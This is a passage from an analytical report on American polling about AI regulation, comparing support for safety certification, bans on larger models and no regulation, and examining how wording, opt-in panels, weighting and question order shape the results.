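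Some of the 79% who favoured the proposal supported it only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated it above 5, so at least 9% of respondents favoured a policy they found no better than tolerable. The survey's results include no "not sure" answer, so the 79% is best compared with other polls' results among people who took a side. Among those people in AIPI's June 2026 survey, support for the formal review was 77%.

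The order of the arguments was slightly unfavourable to pre-testing, because people read an argument against it just before they saw the proposal again. The briefing may have helped pre-testing, because it compared AI testing with drug testing and called this a "preventative approach" before the arguments began. No comparison group answered without the briefing or the arguments, so the survey can't show how many people changed their minds. It does show that support for a certification rule can remain high right after people spend several minutes on the case against it.

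The researchers also found that 78% supported letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, almost the same as for pre-testing. Perhaps people want somebody to check AI and care less about whether the check comes before or after release. If so, they may see little difference between certification and a weaker mandate.

### When safety means slower AI

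Gallup's 2025 survey used answer choices that included a trade-off between safety rules and the speed of AI development. In that survey, 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall note in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

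The question combines two kinds of rules, so someone who cares only about stolen personal data has as much reason to choose the first answer as someone who fears a catastrophe. "Maintain" also makes the rules sound as if they already exist, and people are often reluctant to give up what they have. The 80% result is better evidence of general caution than of support for certifying frontier models.

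Some people may see slower AI development as an added benefit of safety rules. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). This may help explain why, in a September 2026 poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% were opposed (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

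The prospect of losing ground to another country would be a harder test of support for safety rules. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many of those who chose safety over speed also want the US to stay ahead. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. The institute's domestic testing proposals had more support, though respondents to the international question also read that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies.

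Other drawbacks seem to reduce support less. In the same survey, 70% supported making developers protect their systems against foreign theft, even after reading that compliance could be expensive and slow development. This proposal clearly appeals to people who worry about China, so the result doesn't show that expense never matters. None of these questions gave a price. People can easily accept "costly compliance requirements" when somebody else pays, and they might answer differently if asked about a $5 rise in the monthly price of a chatbot.

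### Does support depend on who certifies?

Most Americans doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had at least some confidence (Fox News, 2026). In May, about two-thirds of adults thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

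Support for certification does not seem to depend entirely on trust in the certifier. Only a minority in these figures trust the certifier, but 65% of AIPI's respondents supported a formal safety review in June 2026, after reading that it could give officials "too much control" over which products reach the public. The Maryland survey is stronger evidence because the same people judged both the objection and the policy. Most of those who found the objection convincing still favoured testing.

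People who distrust the government because they expect officials to meddle have a reason to oppose certification, while those who expect officials to do nothing may want a law that forces them to act. CBS asked what policy *will* do, which fits doubts about inaction at least as well as doubts about meddling. Ortutay and Sanders quote a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated that the president lets AI companies do whatever they want. In their poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

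Self-certification by AI companies, the likely alternative to government certification, is also unpopular. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the AI Policy Institute asked who should set and check safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies, a preference people can hold without much trust in officials.

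Trust may still affect how much support a mandate gets. Fox found that only a few groups had a majority confident in government regulation, mainly groups on the right, such as supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%). AIPI's question about testing by government experts fits this pattern, with support from 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. But the parties were only 2 points apart on the formal review, and with about 340 people in each party, the 9-point gap on testing is near the limit of what chance could produce. Any effect of trust in the current administration looks small.

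People clearly prefer independent experts when offered them as an alternative to officials or companies. Vigers and Lall report that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* also found that independent experts were the most trusted to regulate AI.

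Verasight found a smaller gap in June 2026, when 89% supported independent review before release and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a system found to pose a risk. Blocking a release is more drastic than reviewing it, so the 9-point gap may have little to do with trust. Support for blocking was still high, given that most people doubt the government would use this power well. The wording raises support by describing a system already found to pose a risk. In practice, the hard cases would be those where the company and the government disagreed about whether a risk existed.

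The level of government also matters, or at least how pollsters ask about it. In Bold Decision's survey, 51% thought AI policy was best handled federally and 25% preferred the state. A month later, Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive. 47% said yes, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. People may well prefer a federal certifier but accept a state one if the alternative is no certifier.

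AIPI's January 2025 poll described the certifier only as a "government oversight board", which respondents could have imagined as a panel of scientists or a committee of political appointees. The Gallup results suggest that a board of independent experts would have been more popular. But people who name experts as the best testers may also accept officials, so the 24-point gap between experts and officials is a poor estimate of how much support would change.

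California moved towards using outside experts in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

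## Lighter rules and slower development as alternatives

In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 8% of likely voters chose no regulation over a safety mandate. Milder alternatives to government oversight, such as voluntary review or standards companies set for themselves, drew 19% to 24%. Some people who don't want to go without rules entirely would accept light ones, but they are a minority.

Pollsters have also asked about slowing AI development, which sounds milder than banning it. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but it is hard to infer from that answer which policy they want.

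### What "no regulation" leaves out

Under the no-regulation option in June 2026, "all responsibility for illegal activity" would fall on users. Read literally, this would give developers immunity even if they sold a model knowing that customers would use it for fraud. Few advocates of light regulation ask for that. They more often argue that ordinary law on fraud, negligence and defective products already covers AI companies, so new AI-specific rules would add little.

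The option also leaves out the case for light regulation, which the AI Policy Institute gives in its report on the survey. Sceptics of regulation argue that AI is speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small businesses work on a scale once reserved for large ones. They say premature rules would lose these gains and give ground to China. The question included none of these arguments, although earlier questions had mentioned red tape and slower innovation.

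Even so, a fairer description might not raise support much, because having no rules at all seems to be unpopular. Other pollsters have found about the same level of support without the sentence about users. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about one in ten registered voters told Fox News in December 2025 that nobody should regulate AI. In June 2026, 8.7% ticked "doing nothing" on a list of possible AI policies in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Gallup's figure for fast development with fewer rules is similar, at 9%.

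### Milder alternatives to oversight

The AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 people to choose between a lighter and a stricter approach in five questions about advanced AI:

| Lighter option | Stricter option | Lighter | Stricter | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Required guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| Focus on AI opportunity | Active government review before release | 19% | 69% | 12% |
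| Light-touch oversight | Formal government review before wide release | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Voluntary review | Required government review before release | 22% | 65% | 14% |
| Company-led standards | Government-led standards | 24% | 62% | 14% |

At least 16% of respondents (24 − 8) chose company-led standards but did not choose no regulation.

The lighter options are quite different policies. Voluntary review lets companies decide whether the government may test their models, much like the current federal scheme. Under light-touch oversight, companies test their own models and the government steps in mainly after something goes wrong. Under company-led standards, companies write the rules and judge whether they have met them.

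The option to focus on opportunity is closest in substance to no regulation, because the government would avoid creating review requirements. But its description also includes helping American companies develop AI quickly, and it doesn't mention illegal activity. It got more than twice as much support as no regulation, which suggests that some people rejected no regulation because of its unattractive wording.

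The table can't prove this, because the stricter option changed too. The alternative to no regulation was "guardrails", a friendly word, and its description never mentions a government body. The alternative to every milder option was government review or government standards. Some people may like guardrails but not want officials inspecting models, and they would switch to the lighter option however it was worded.

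The January 2025 survey helps separate these explanations. Its mandate gave a government board the power to hold back a model, yet the AI Policy Institute found that only 7% preferred no regulation. A strong government role evidently isn't enough to drive people to the lighter side. The milder options therefore more likely did better because people liked them than because people objected to the government's role, although the two surveys were 17 months apart and sampled different groups.

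It is still unclear whether people preferred the policy itself or responded to its more favorable wording. A pollster could test this by keeping the guardrails text fixed and describing the no-regulation option in two ways. Half the sample would read the current text, and the other half would read that existing laws still apply to developers and that new rules might delay useful products.

Introductory arguments seem to have mattered less. Three of the milder options followed a sentence or two on each side of the debate. The question on voluntary review had no introduction, and its 22% falls within the range of the other three.

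Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The question included one reason for each option. Among those who chose either option, 30% favoured minimal regulation, slightly more than the 28% who favoured company-led standards in AIPI's survey.

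Voluntary review also looks much more popular when respondents aren't offered a stricter alternative. The 59% who supported government safety testing in AIPI's June survey had read that the government "has been working with major AI companies" to let its experts test models. That arrangement was voluntary, though the question didn't say so. AIPI counts the 59% as support for oversight, but defenders of the voluntary scheme could cite the same figure. Only the question that asked people to choose between the two shows that most prefer compulsory review, by 65% to 22%.

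### Who should be in charge

In Fox's December 2025 poll, 28% of voters said the tech industry should oversee AI, more than named any other body. State governments had 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. The tech industry's lead seems at first to contradict AIPI on company-led rules, but Balara describes voters as divided.

The industry came first only because support for government was split among three options. States, Congress and the president together received 61%, compared with 28% for the industry. AIPI's question on safety standards offered only one government option, and government led 62% to 24%.

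Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, likewise found no consensus in August 2026 on who should monitor AI safety. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, was the most popular choice with 23%, ahead of an industry coalition. When a survey lists many possible regulators, even one that most people would accept can receive a small share of the answers.

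Voters may want both government and industry to take responsibility for regulating AI. When Fox News (2026) asked about each separately in May, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation and 51% said the same of the federal government. A certification law could give responsibility to both, with companies running the tests and officials checking the results.

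### When caution means falling behind

Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down. President Trump used it in September 2026, and he promised not to allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks to the US, and advancing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose the careful approach and 20% the rapid one. Fox News (2025) drew its 1,001 respondents at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by phone, so this result doesn't depend on opt-in panels.

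These figures include almost no "not sure" answers, so they are best compared with AIPI's results among people who took a side. Of those people, 78% preferred safety review to a focus on opportunity. The question's introduction also mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors. In May 2026, Fox asked about innovation instead of China and got the same split, with 80% wanting regulation to put protecting the public first and 19% wanting it to promote innovation.

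However, "careful" development is easy to support, and the December question didn't mention any law. In that poll, about 38% said the tech industry should oversee AI or wanted no regulation, but only 20% chose rapid development. So at least 18% of voters must have wanted careful development without choosing any part of government to oversee it. The 80% is good evidence that people want caution, but much weaker evidence that they want a safety mandate.

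AIPI's January 2025 survey shows more directly what happens when a question adds a cost. It asked the same people twice in a row about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies:

- With no argument against the standards, 68% supported them and 9% were opposed.
- After reading that critics call them burdensome and a threat to innovation and access to AI, 64% agreed with the supporters and 15% with the critics.

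The objection changed only a few people's answers. But the second question also gave the supporters' argument about protecting vital systems from adversaries like China, which may have offset some of the objection's effect. People may also be reluctant to change their answer right after backing a policy.

A lighter approach did better when AIPI presented it as a way to stay ahead of China. In January 2025, AIPI asked how the US should keep its lead, taking for granted that it wanted to. Export controls and security requirements to hold China back got 45%, subsidies and limits on regulation to speed America up got 25%, and 30% were unsure. Among those who took a side on each question, 36% chose subsidies and less regulation here, while only 9% chose no regulation over a mandate elsewhere in the survey. Some of the 36% may have been attracted by the subsidies, since respondents couldn't choose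 less regulation without them.

Security and innovation were the two sides of another AIPI question, and a small change to it shows how easily the China argument can switch sides:

| | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security answer | Keep powerful AI from America's enemies | The same, plus "maintaining America's strategic advantage" |
| Chose security | 52% | 71% |
| Chose freedom for developers to innovate | 27% | 17% |
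| Not sure | 21% | 12% |

In 2025, people who wanted to outpace China had a good reason to choose freedom to innovate, but the new phrase in 2026 gave them a reason to choose security instead. Opinion may also have changed between the surveys, so the phrase may not explain all of the 19-point rise.

Competing with China also seems to matter less to people when they can compare it with other goals. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Gallup's polling, a much larger share, 79%, called it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, but AP-NORC probably set a higher bar by counting only "extremely"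 and "very" important.

None of these questions tests the China argument in the choice between a ban and a mandate, where it should matter most. AIPI's ban would require American companies to stop building more powerful systems while Chinese companies could continue, whereas its mandate would let American companies keep building. Mentioning China would therefore probably reduce support for the ban more than for the mandate, but AIPI's wording leaves China out.

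### Thinking that AI is moving too fast

In five national polls from 2026, at least 60% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast:

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | About 63% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
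| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The highest share answering "too fast", 71%, comes from YouGov (2026), where the three answers add up to 100% and nobody is counted as unsure. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, "too fast" fell to 65%, but about 12% of people did not choose any of the three answers. Among people with a view, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly, so the drop from 71% to 65% does not show that Americans had become less concerned.

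In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% gave that answer and 16% were not sure. YouGov's figure is higher, at 71%, but Pew's is higher among people who expressed a view. AP-NORC's result is lower on that measure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel.

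Not every poll finds such a large majority. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of 1,502 registered voters said in September that AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low figure.

Fox News asked about the *use* of AI and YouGov about its development, but the questions are about whether people feel AI is moving too fast, and people can feel that way for reasons that call for different policies. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry could easily say AI is moving too fast, but neither a ban on larger models nor a certificate against bioweapons would do much to keep existing self-driving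 technology off the road.

People who worry about the most powerful models can also disagree about the remedy. A ban or a safety mandate would probably slow development, but some people may want companies to slow down voluntarily instead, just as many people think house prices rise too fast without wanting price controls.

Comparing polls shows that thinking AI is moving too fast is only loosely connected to which policy people prefer. If AP-NORC's adults and AIPI's likely voters had the same opinions, 64% would think AI is moving too fast and 21% would choose a ban over a mandate. Even if everyone in the 21% thought AI was moving too fast, they would be only a third of the people who think so. Since 78% chose the mandate over no regulation, at least 14% of the public would want a mandate without thinking AI is moving too fast.

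Support for rapid development shows a similar mismatch. Fox found that 20% of voters preferred it in December 2025, but a month later only 6% said the use of AI was moving too slowly. Most people who prefer rapid development presumably think the current pace is about right.

### Slowing down without stopping

By September 2026, slower development had become a serious political proposal. Fortune reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A CBS News poll published that month found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

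The CBS finding is more relevant to proposals to end AI research altogether, like the ban in the Searchlight poll, than to AIPI's ban. AIPI's ban would leave existing systems alone, and many people might describe it as slowing AI development.

"Slow" also doesn't specify how much or by what means. A month of government testing before each release would slow development, and so would a ten-year limit on computing power. People who want AI to slow down could disagree about a bill that did either. In response to FLI's question, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, which specifies regulation as the means but not how slow development should be.

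### The compromise effect

Slowing down may have another advantage in surveys, because it lies between stopping and carrying on as before. People tend to choose an option more often when there are more extreme options on either side of it, which is known as the compromise effect.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, and Amos Tversky, a psychologist, gave a well-known example in 1992. People who chose between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, 57% took the mid-priced one. Adding the expensive camera made the mid-priced one more popular, even though a new option should only draw buyers away from the existing ones.

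The same thing could happen with AI policy. Suppose that 100 people choose between light-touch oversight and certification, and a pollster then adds a ban (the numbers are invented):

| | Two options | Ban added, preferences fixed | Ban added, with a compromise effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 50 | 50 | 38 |
| Certification | 50 | 40 | 52 |
| Ban | Not offered | 10 | 10 |

If preferences are fixed, adding a ban to the survey options draws away only the 10 certification supporters who wanted a ban all along. With a compromise effect, 12 supporters of a light touch also switch to certification because it looks moderate next to a ban. Certification then gains two supporters overall, although its description hasn't changed.

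A compromise effect changes what people prefer, or at least what they say they prefer. A middle policy has a separate advantage when people choose between pairs of policies, which doesn't require anyone's preferences to change.

AIPI's paired questions mostly avoid the problem because each offers only two policies, though respondents could still remember a policy from an earlier question. If the questions were asked in the published order, respondents in January 2025 had already read about the ban when they chose between the mandate and no regulation, but respondents in June 2026 had not. In both surveys, 91% of those who took a side chose the mandate, so reading about the ban first doesn't seem to have increased support for the mandate. However, the wording changed between the surveys, which could have hidden a small effect.

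AIPI asked one question with a middle option, about state AI laws. Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let states regulate at all. A compromise effect may have helped the middle answer, but many people could want a federal law and accept state laws until there is one. Telling these explanations apart would require a two-option version of the question.

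Pollsters can also make a lighter policy the middle option. If a question offered no regulation, voluntary review and required certification, voluntary review might well get more than 22%. An AI company that wanted to show public support for voluntary testing would get a better result from that question than from AIPI's.

### All three policies in one question

No published American poll seems to have asked people to make a single choice among a ban on larger systems, a safety mandate and no regulation. AIPI's 2024 question about four approaches came close, but its results add up to more than 100%. FLI's question about superhuman AI didn't include a government mandate as an option and didn't cover more powerful systems that fall short of superhuman.

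If people answered consistently with their choices in AIPI's June 2026 pairs, the mandate would come first in such a question, with at least 44%. A compromise effect could raise its share above the 66% it got against the ban alone.

A pollster could test whether offering a ban makes formal review look like the moderate choice. One random group would choose between light-touch oversight and formal review, and a second would choose among those two and a ban. Adding a stricter option gives people who prefer light-touch oversight to formal review little reason to change their answer. If support for light-touch oversight were clearly lower in the second group, the ban would have made formal review look moderate.

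## Who answers, how many are unsure and how firm the answers are

All the direct comparisons between a ban, a safety mandate and no regulation come from AIPI's online panels. The June 2026 panels were opt-in and came from Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey respondents. People who sign up for surveys may differ from those who wouldn't, and most respondents have probably given little thought to a ban on more powerful AI.

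### How an opt-in panel can mislead

According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov was almost certainly wrong in reporting that one in five Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made news around the world.

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a check on an opt-in poll. In January 2024, researchers put the same question in the same words to 5,140 adults on a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen home addresses. Among those under 30, 3% agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 20% in the opt-in poll, and 23% opposed legal abortion, compared with 48%.

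The likely cause is "bogus respondents", who click through surveys as fast as possible to collect the reward. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Of those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who called themselves Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. Some people may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past the screening questions.

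Careless answers distort rare opinions far more than common ones. If 5% of a sample said yes to everything, an opinion that 3% of the others hold would appear to have 8% support, while one that 60% hold would appear to have 62%.

AIPI's paired questions have no "yes" option, so a habit of clicking "yes" can't skew them, though random clicking still can. The share choosing the least popular answer gives a rough limit on random clicking. In June 2026, 8% chose no regulation over a mandate. Someone clicking at random would choose no regulation as often as any other answer, so random clicks can't have added more than 8 points to any policy in that question. If people were equally careless when they compared the ban with the mandate, at least 13 of the ban's 21 points came from people who meant their answer. The same calculation for January 2025 also gives 13. The limit also covers people who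 always click the first option, because the published questions list no regulation first in one pair and the ban first in the other.

Random clicks also bring the percentages for each answer closer together, so removing them would widen the mandate's lead. AIPI's attention checks should help filter them out, though a person can pass a check and still rush through the rest of the survey.

AIPI's main evidence that its panel is accurate is a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. But YouGov, which conducted the poll about the Holocaust, also draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* points out. Two opt-in panels would produce similar results even if both were wrong in the same direction.

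Opt-in polls can still measure voting intentions about as well as more traditional methods, according to Pew Research Center. The measured preference for a mandate over a ban is also much less vulnerable to their errors than estimates of Holocaust denial are, because it is a majority view in the whole sample rather than a rare view among young people.

### What random samples have found

No pollster seems to have put AIPI's three pairs to a probability sample. The closest is a September 2026 question from Quinnipiac University, which dials randomly generated phone numbers (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). It offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. The poll found that 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.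 That leaves at most 23% for the other two options combined.

Among people who chose either stopping or slowing down in this poll, 39% chose stopping, compared with 24% who chose the ban among those who took a side in AIPI's June survey. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Safety that "can be evaluated" is a much easier condition to meet than research that proves systems safe, this poll's question doesn't mention making anything illegal, and slowing down is vaguer than a safety mandate. Still, the results don't suggest that AIPI's panel overstated support for stopping, and the milder option won in both polls.

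In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults from its randomly recruited panel about regulation. Of these, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount, and 8% too much. In AIPI's poll, 8% also preferred no regulation to a mandate. The two questions measure different things, since someone could think the government has done too much and still want a few rules, but in both polls fewer than a tenth of respondents opposed regulation.

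The two panels show opposite age patterns. When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, 41% of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, younger adults were more pessimistic: 47% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The questions differ, and a person can worry about risks while expecting a good result overall. But careless respondents who claim to be young would also produce a pattern like AIPI's, because their answers would pull a measured majority for concern towards an even split. Until somebody asks both panels the same question, AIPI's figures for young people deserve less trust than its totals.

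### What the margin of error covers

A simple random sample of 1,228 people would have a margin of about 2.8 points, but AIPI reported 3.5 for January 2025. Running the usual formula backwards gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted random interviews that would have the same margin. For a margin *m* and a share of one half, it is

effective sample size = (0.98 / *m*)².

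For *m* = 0.035, this comes to 784, so in terms of luck AIPI's 1,228 interviews were worth about 780.

Weighting causes the loss. When some people's answers count for more than others', the result depends more heavily on fewer people. If each person has a weight *w*, the effective sample size is roughly

(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

If half of 100 people have a weight of 1.5 and the other half have a weight of 0.5, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 125, so the sample is as precise as 100² / 125 = 80 unweighted interviews.

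| Survey | Interviews | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Effective interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 780 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 545 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 790 |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2,000 |

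Weighting normally reduces a poll's effective sample size by a third or more, even for a good random panel like Annenberg's. Bryson Gillette weighted FLI's results, but the reported margin of error doesn't allow for this and is therefore too small. If weighting reduced FLI's effective sample by the same proportion as Annenberg's, the true margin would be 2.8 points, still the smallest in the table because FLI had the largest sample. The firm also describes all its respondents as "randomly selected", but some came from a panel of volunteers and so were not a random sample of the public.

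A share near 20% has a smaller margin of error than one near 50%. In AIPI's surveys, 20% preferred the ban to a mandate in January 2025, with a margin of about 2.8 points, and 21% did in June 2026, with a margin of about 3.4. The plausible ranges are therefore 17% to 23% and 18% to 24%. The 1-point rise has a margin of about 4.4 points, so support could have fallen by 3 points or risen by 5. Sampling error is too small to hide a majority for the ban, since the mandate led by 45 points in June, with a margin of about 7.

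All these margins are valid only if, after weighting, the people on the panel are like everyone else, which the arithmetic doesn't test. The ban and the mandate would be tied among the public only if the June survey were wrong by 22 or 23 points on each. In its comparison, Pew found an error that large on abortion, but it was among people under 30, who are about a fifth of adults. A 25-point error confined to that group would move the national figure by only 5 points.

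### Unsure answers and middle answers

Far more people say they are unsure when a survey lists "not sure" as an answer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of February and March 2026, 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, but only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much. Presumably only the first question offered "not sure" as an answer, since people are unlikely to be so much clearer about the second. On new local data centres, nobody was unsure, but 30% chose the middle answer, "neither".

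A middle answer can be a real opinion. Someone who sees large benefits and large dangers in AI isn't unsure about it. Roser compares five surveys of Americans' general views on AI and leaves out every opt-in poll. Three of them show how much the middle matters:

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |
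| Annenberg, June–July: effect on the US | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac, March: more harm or more good | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 62% |

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, which is Roser's main point, but the size of the gap varies. Pew's ratio is nearly six to one, while Quinnipiac's is less than two to one. One possible reason is that many people who choose a middle answer would lean positive if they had to pick a side. The questions differ too much to be sure, but this is a reason for caution about any calculation that drops people who didn't take a side, because it assumes they would divide like everyone else, which may well be wrong here.

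AIPI's pairs have a "not sure" answer but no middle option, such as "both are equally good" or "both are unacceptable". People who are torn and people who have no idea therefore end up in the same group.

That helps to explain why 34% of respondents were unsure between a ban and no regulation in January 2025. Many of them did have views on AI regulation. Only 20% were unsure between a mandate and no regulation, so at least 14% chose a side on that question but not on the ban. The simplest explanation is that they disliked both a ban and no regulation.

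People may also have been unsure because they were still getting used to the task, since the choice between the ban and no regulation came first of the three. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) put the choice between the mandate and no regulation first instead. The choice between the ban and no regulation still had the most unsure answers, at 19% compared with 13% and 14% for the other two, as it did in AIPI's two other surveys of 2026. The lack of a moderate option therefore seems to matter more than the order. But the gap fell from 12 to 14 points in 2025 to 5 or 6 in June 2026, so coming first may also have had some effect.

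Unsure answers were also common in the January survey. The AI Policy Institute found that 39% were unsure about a foundation to support the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that then housed the AI Safety Institute, and 38% were unsure about a bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Probably few people had heard of either proposal, so it was good that the survey let them say they were unsure.

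### Whether people have an opinion to report

In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion on it.

Philip Converse, another political scientist, had named the problem in 1964. He used surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, people's answers in one survey poorly predicted their answers in the next. Yet answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 ones less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions, while the rest answered as if at random. He called these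 seemingly random answers non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people with real opinions could still give unstable answers if the questions were vague. Answers to a question about "more powerful systems" could be unstable because the wording is vague, because people lack real opinions, or both.

Rethink Priorities (2023) raised the same worry about its own poll on a pause. Because AI policy was complicated and probably new to most respondents, the researchers wanted further work to check that they were measuring meaningful attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions". One reason for caution is that they estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas a Monmouth University poll about three months earlier had found 9%. The public is unlikely to have become five times as optimistic in three months, and the two polls asked the question differently. Monmouth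 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer gradations in its answers. In its poll, 46% expected equal good and harm, compared with 19% in the later one. By March 2026, Quinnipiac's figure for more good than harm was 34%.

The best evidence on how stable people's answers are comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for the effect they expected AI to have on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI. Since people should know roughly how often they use something, general views of AI seem to be about as stable as reports of one's own habits, though the figure for expected effects leaves out people who weren't sure.

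For data centres the correlation was 0.55, but there was also a real change in opinion. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and the change was just as large among the people interviewed twice. By the summer, Annenberg's figure was higher than both of AIPI's results for a ban on local data centres. The share saying the government had regulated AI too little barely changed, from 65% to 68%. Annenberg published no correlation for that question, so people may have switched in both directions without changing the total much.

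Nobody seems to have asked the same people twice, months apart, to choose between a ban and mandatory safety certification. AIPI found 20% and 21% support for a ban, but in separate samples, so its results can't show whether the same fifth of the public kept supporting it or some people changed their minds.

Random answers can't explain the mandate's lead, because they would split evenly. But people without an opinion may choose whichever policy sounds more reasonable, and adding guardrails probably sounds more reasonable than making something illegal. The mandate also won easily in 2025 under a drier name, with a longer description and a government board, so its lead doesn't depend on one appealing word. Still, some of its supporters may have had no view until they read the question, and a campaign could change their minds. In the Existential Risk Observatory's small 2023 study, support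 for a pause rose 15 points after a single news item.

### What people had just been asked

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States when that question came first. The share was 73% when the question came after one about whether a communist country should admit American reporters. People who had just demanded fair treatment for American reporters found it hard to refuse the same to communist reporters.

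The two main AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveys asked very different questions before the one about the ban. In the January 2025 survey, the question about the ban and no regulation came tenth, after questions about theft by foreign adversaries, exports to China and how the US should keep its lead over China. A ban on larger American systems conflicts with keeping that lead, so this order may have made some people hesitate.

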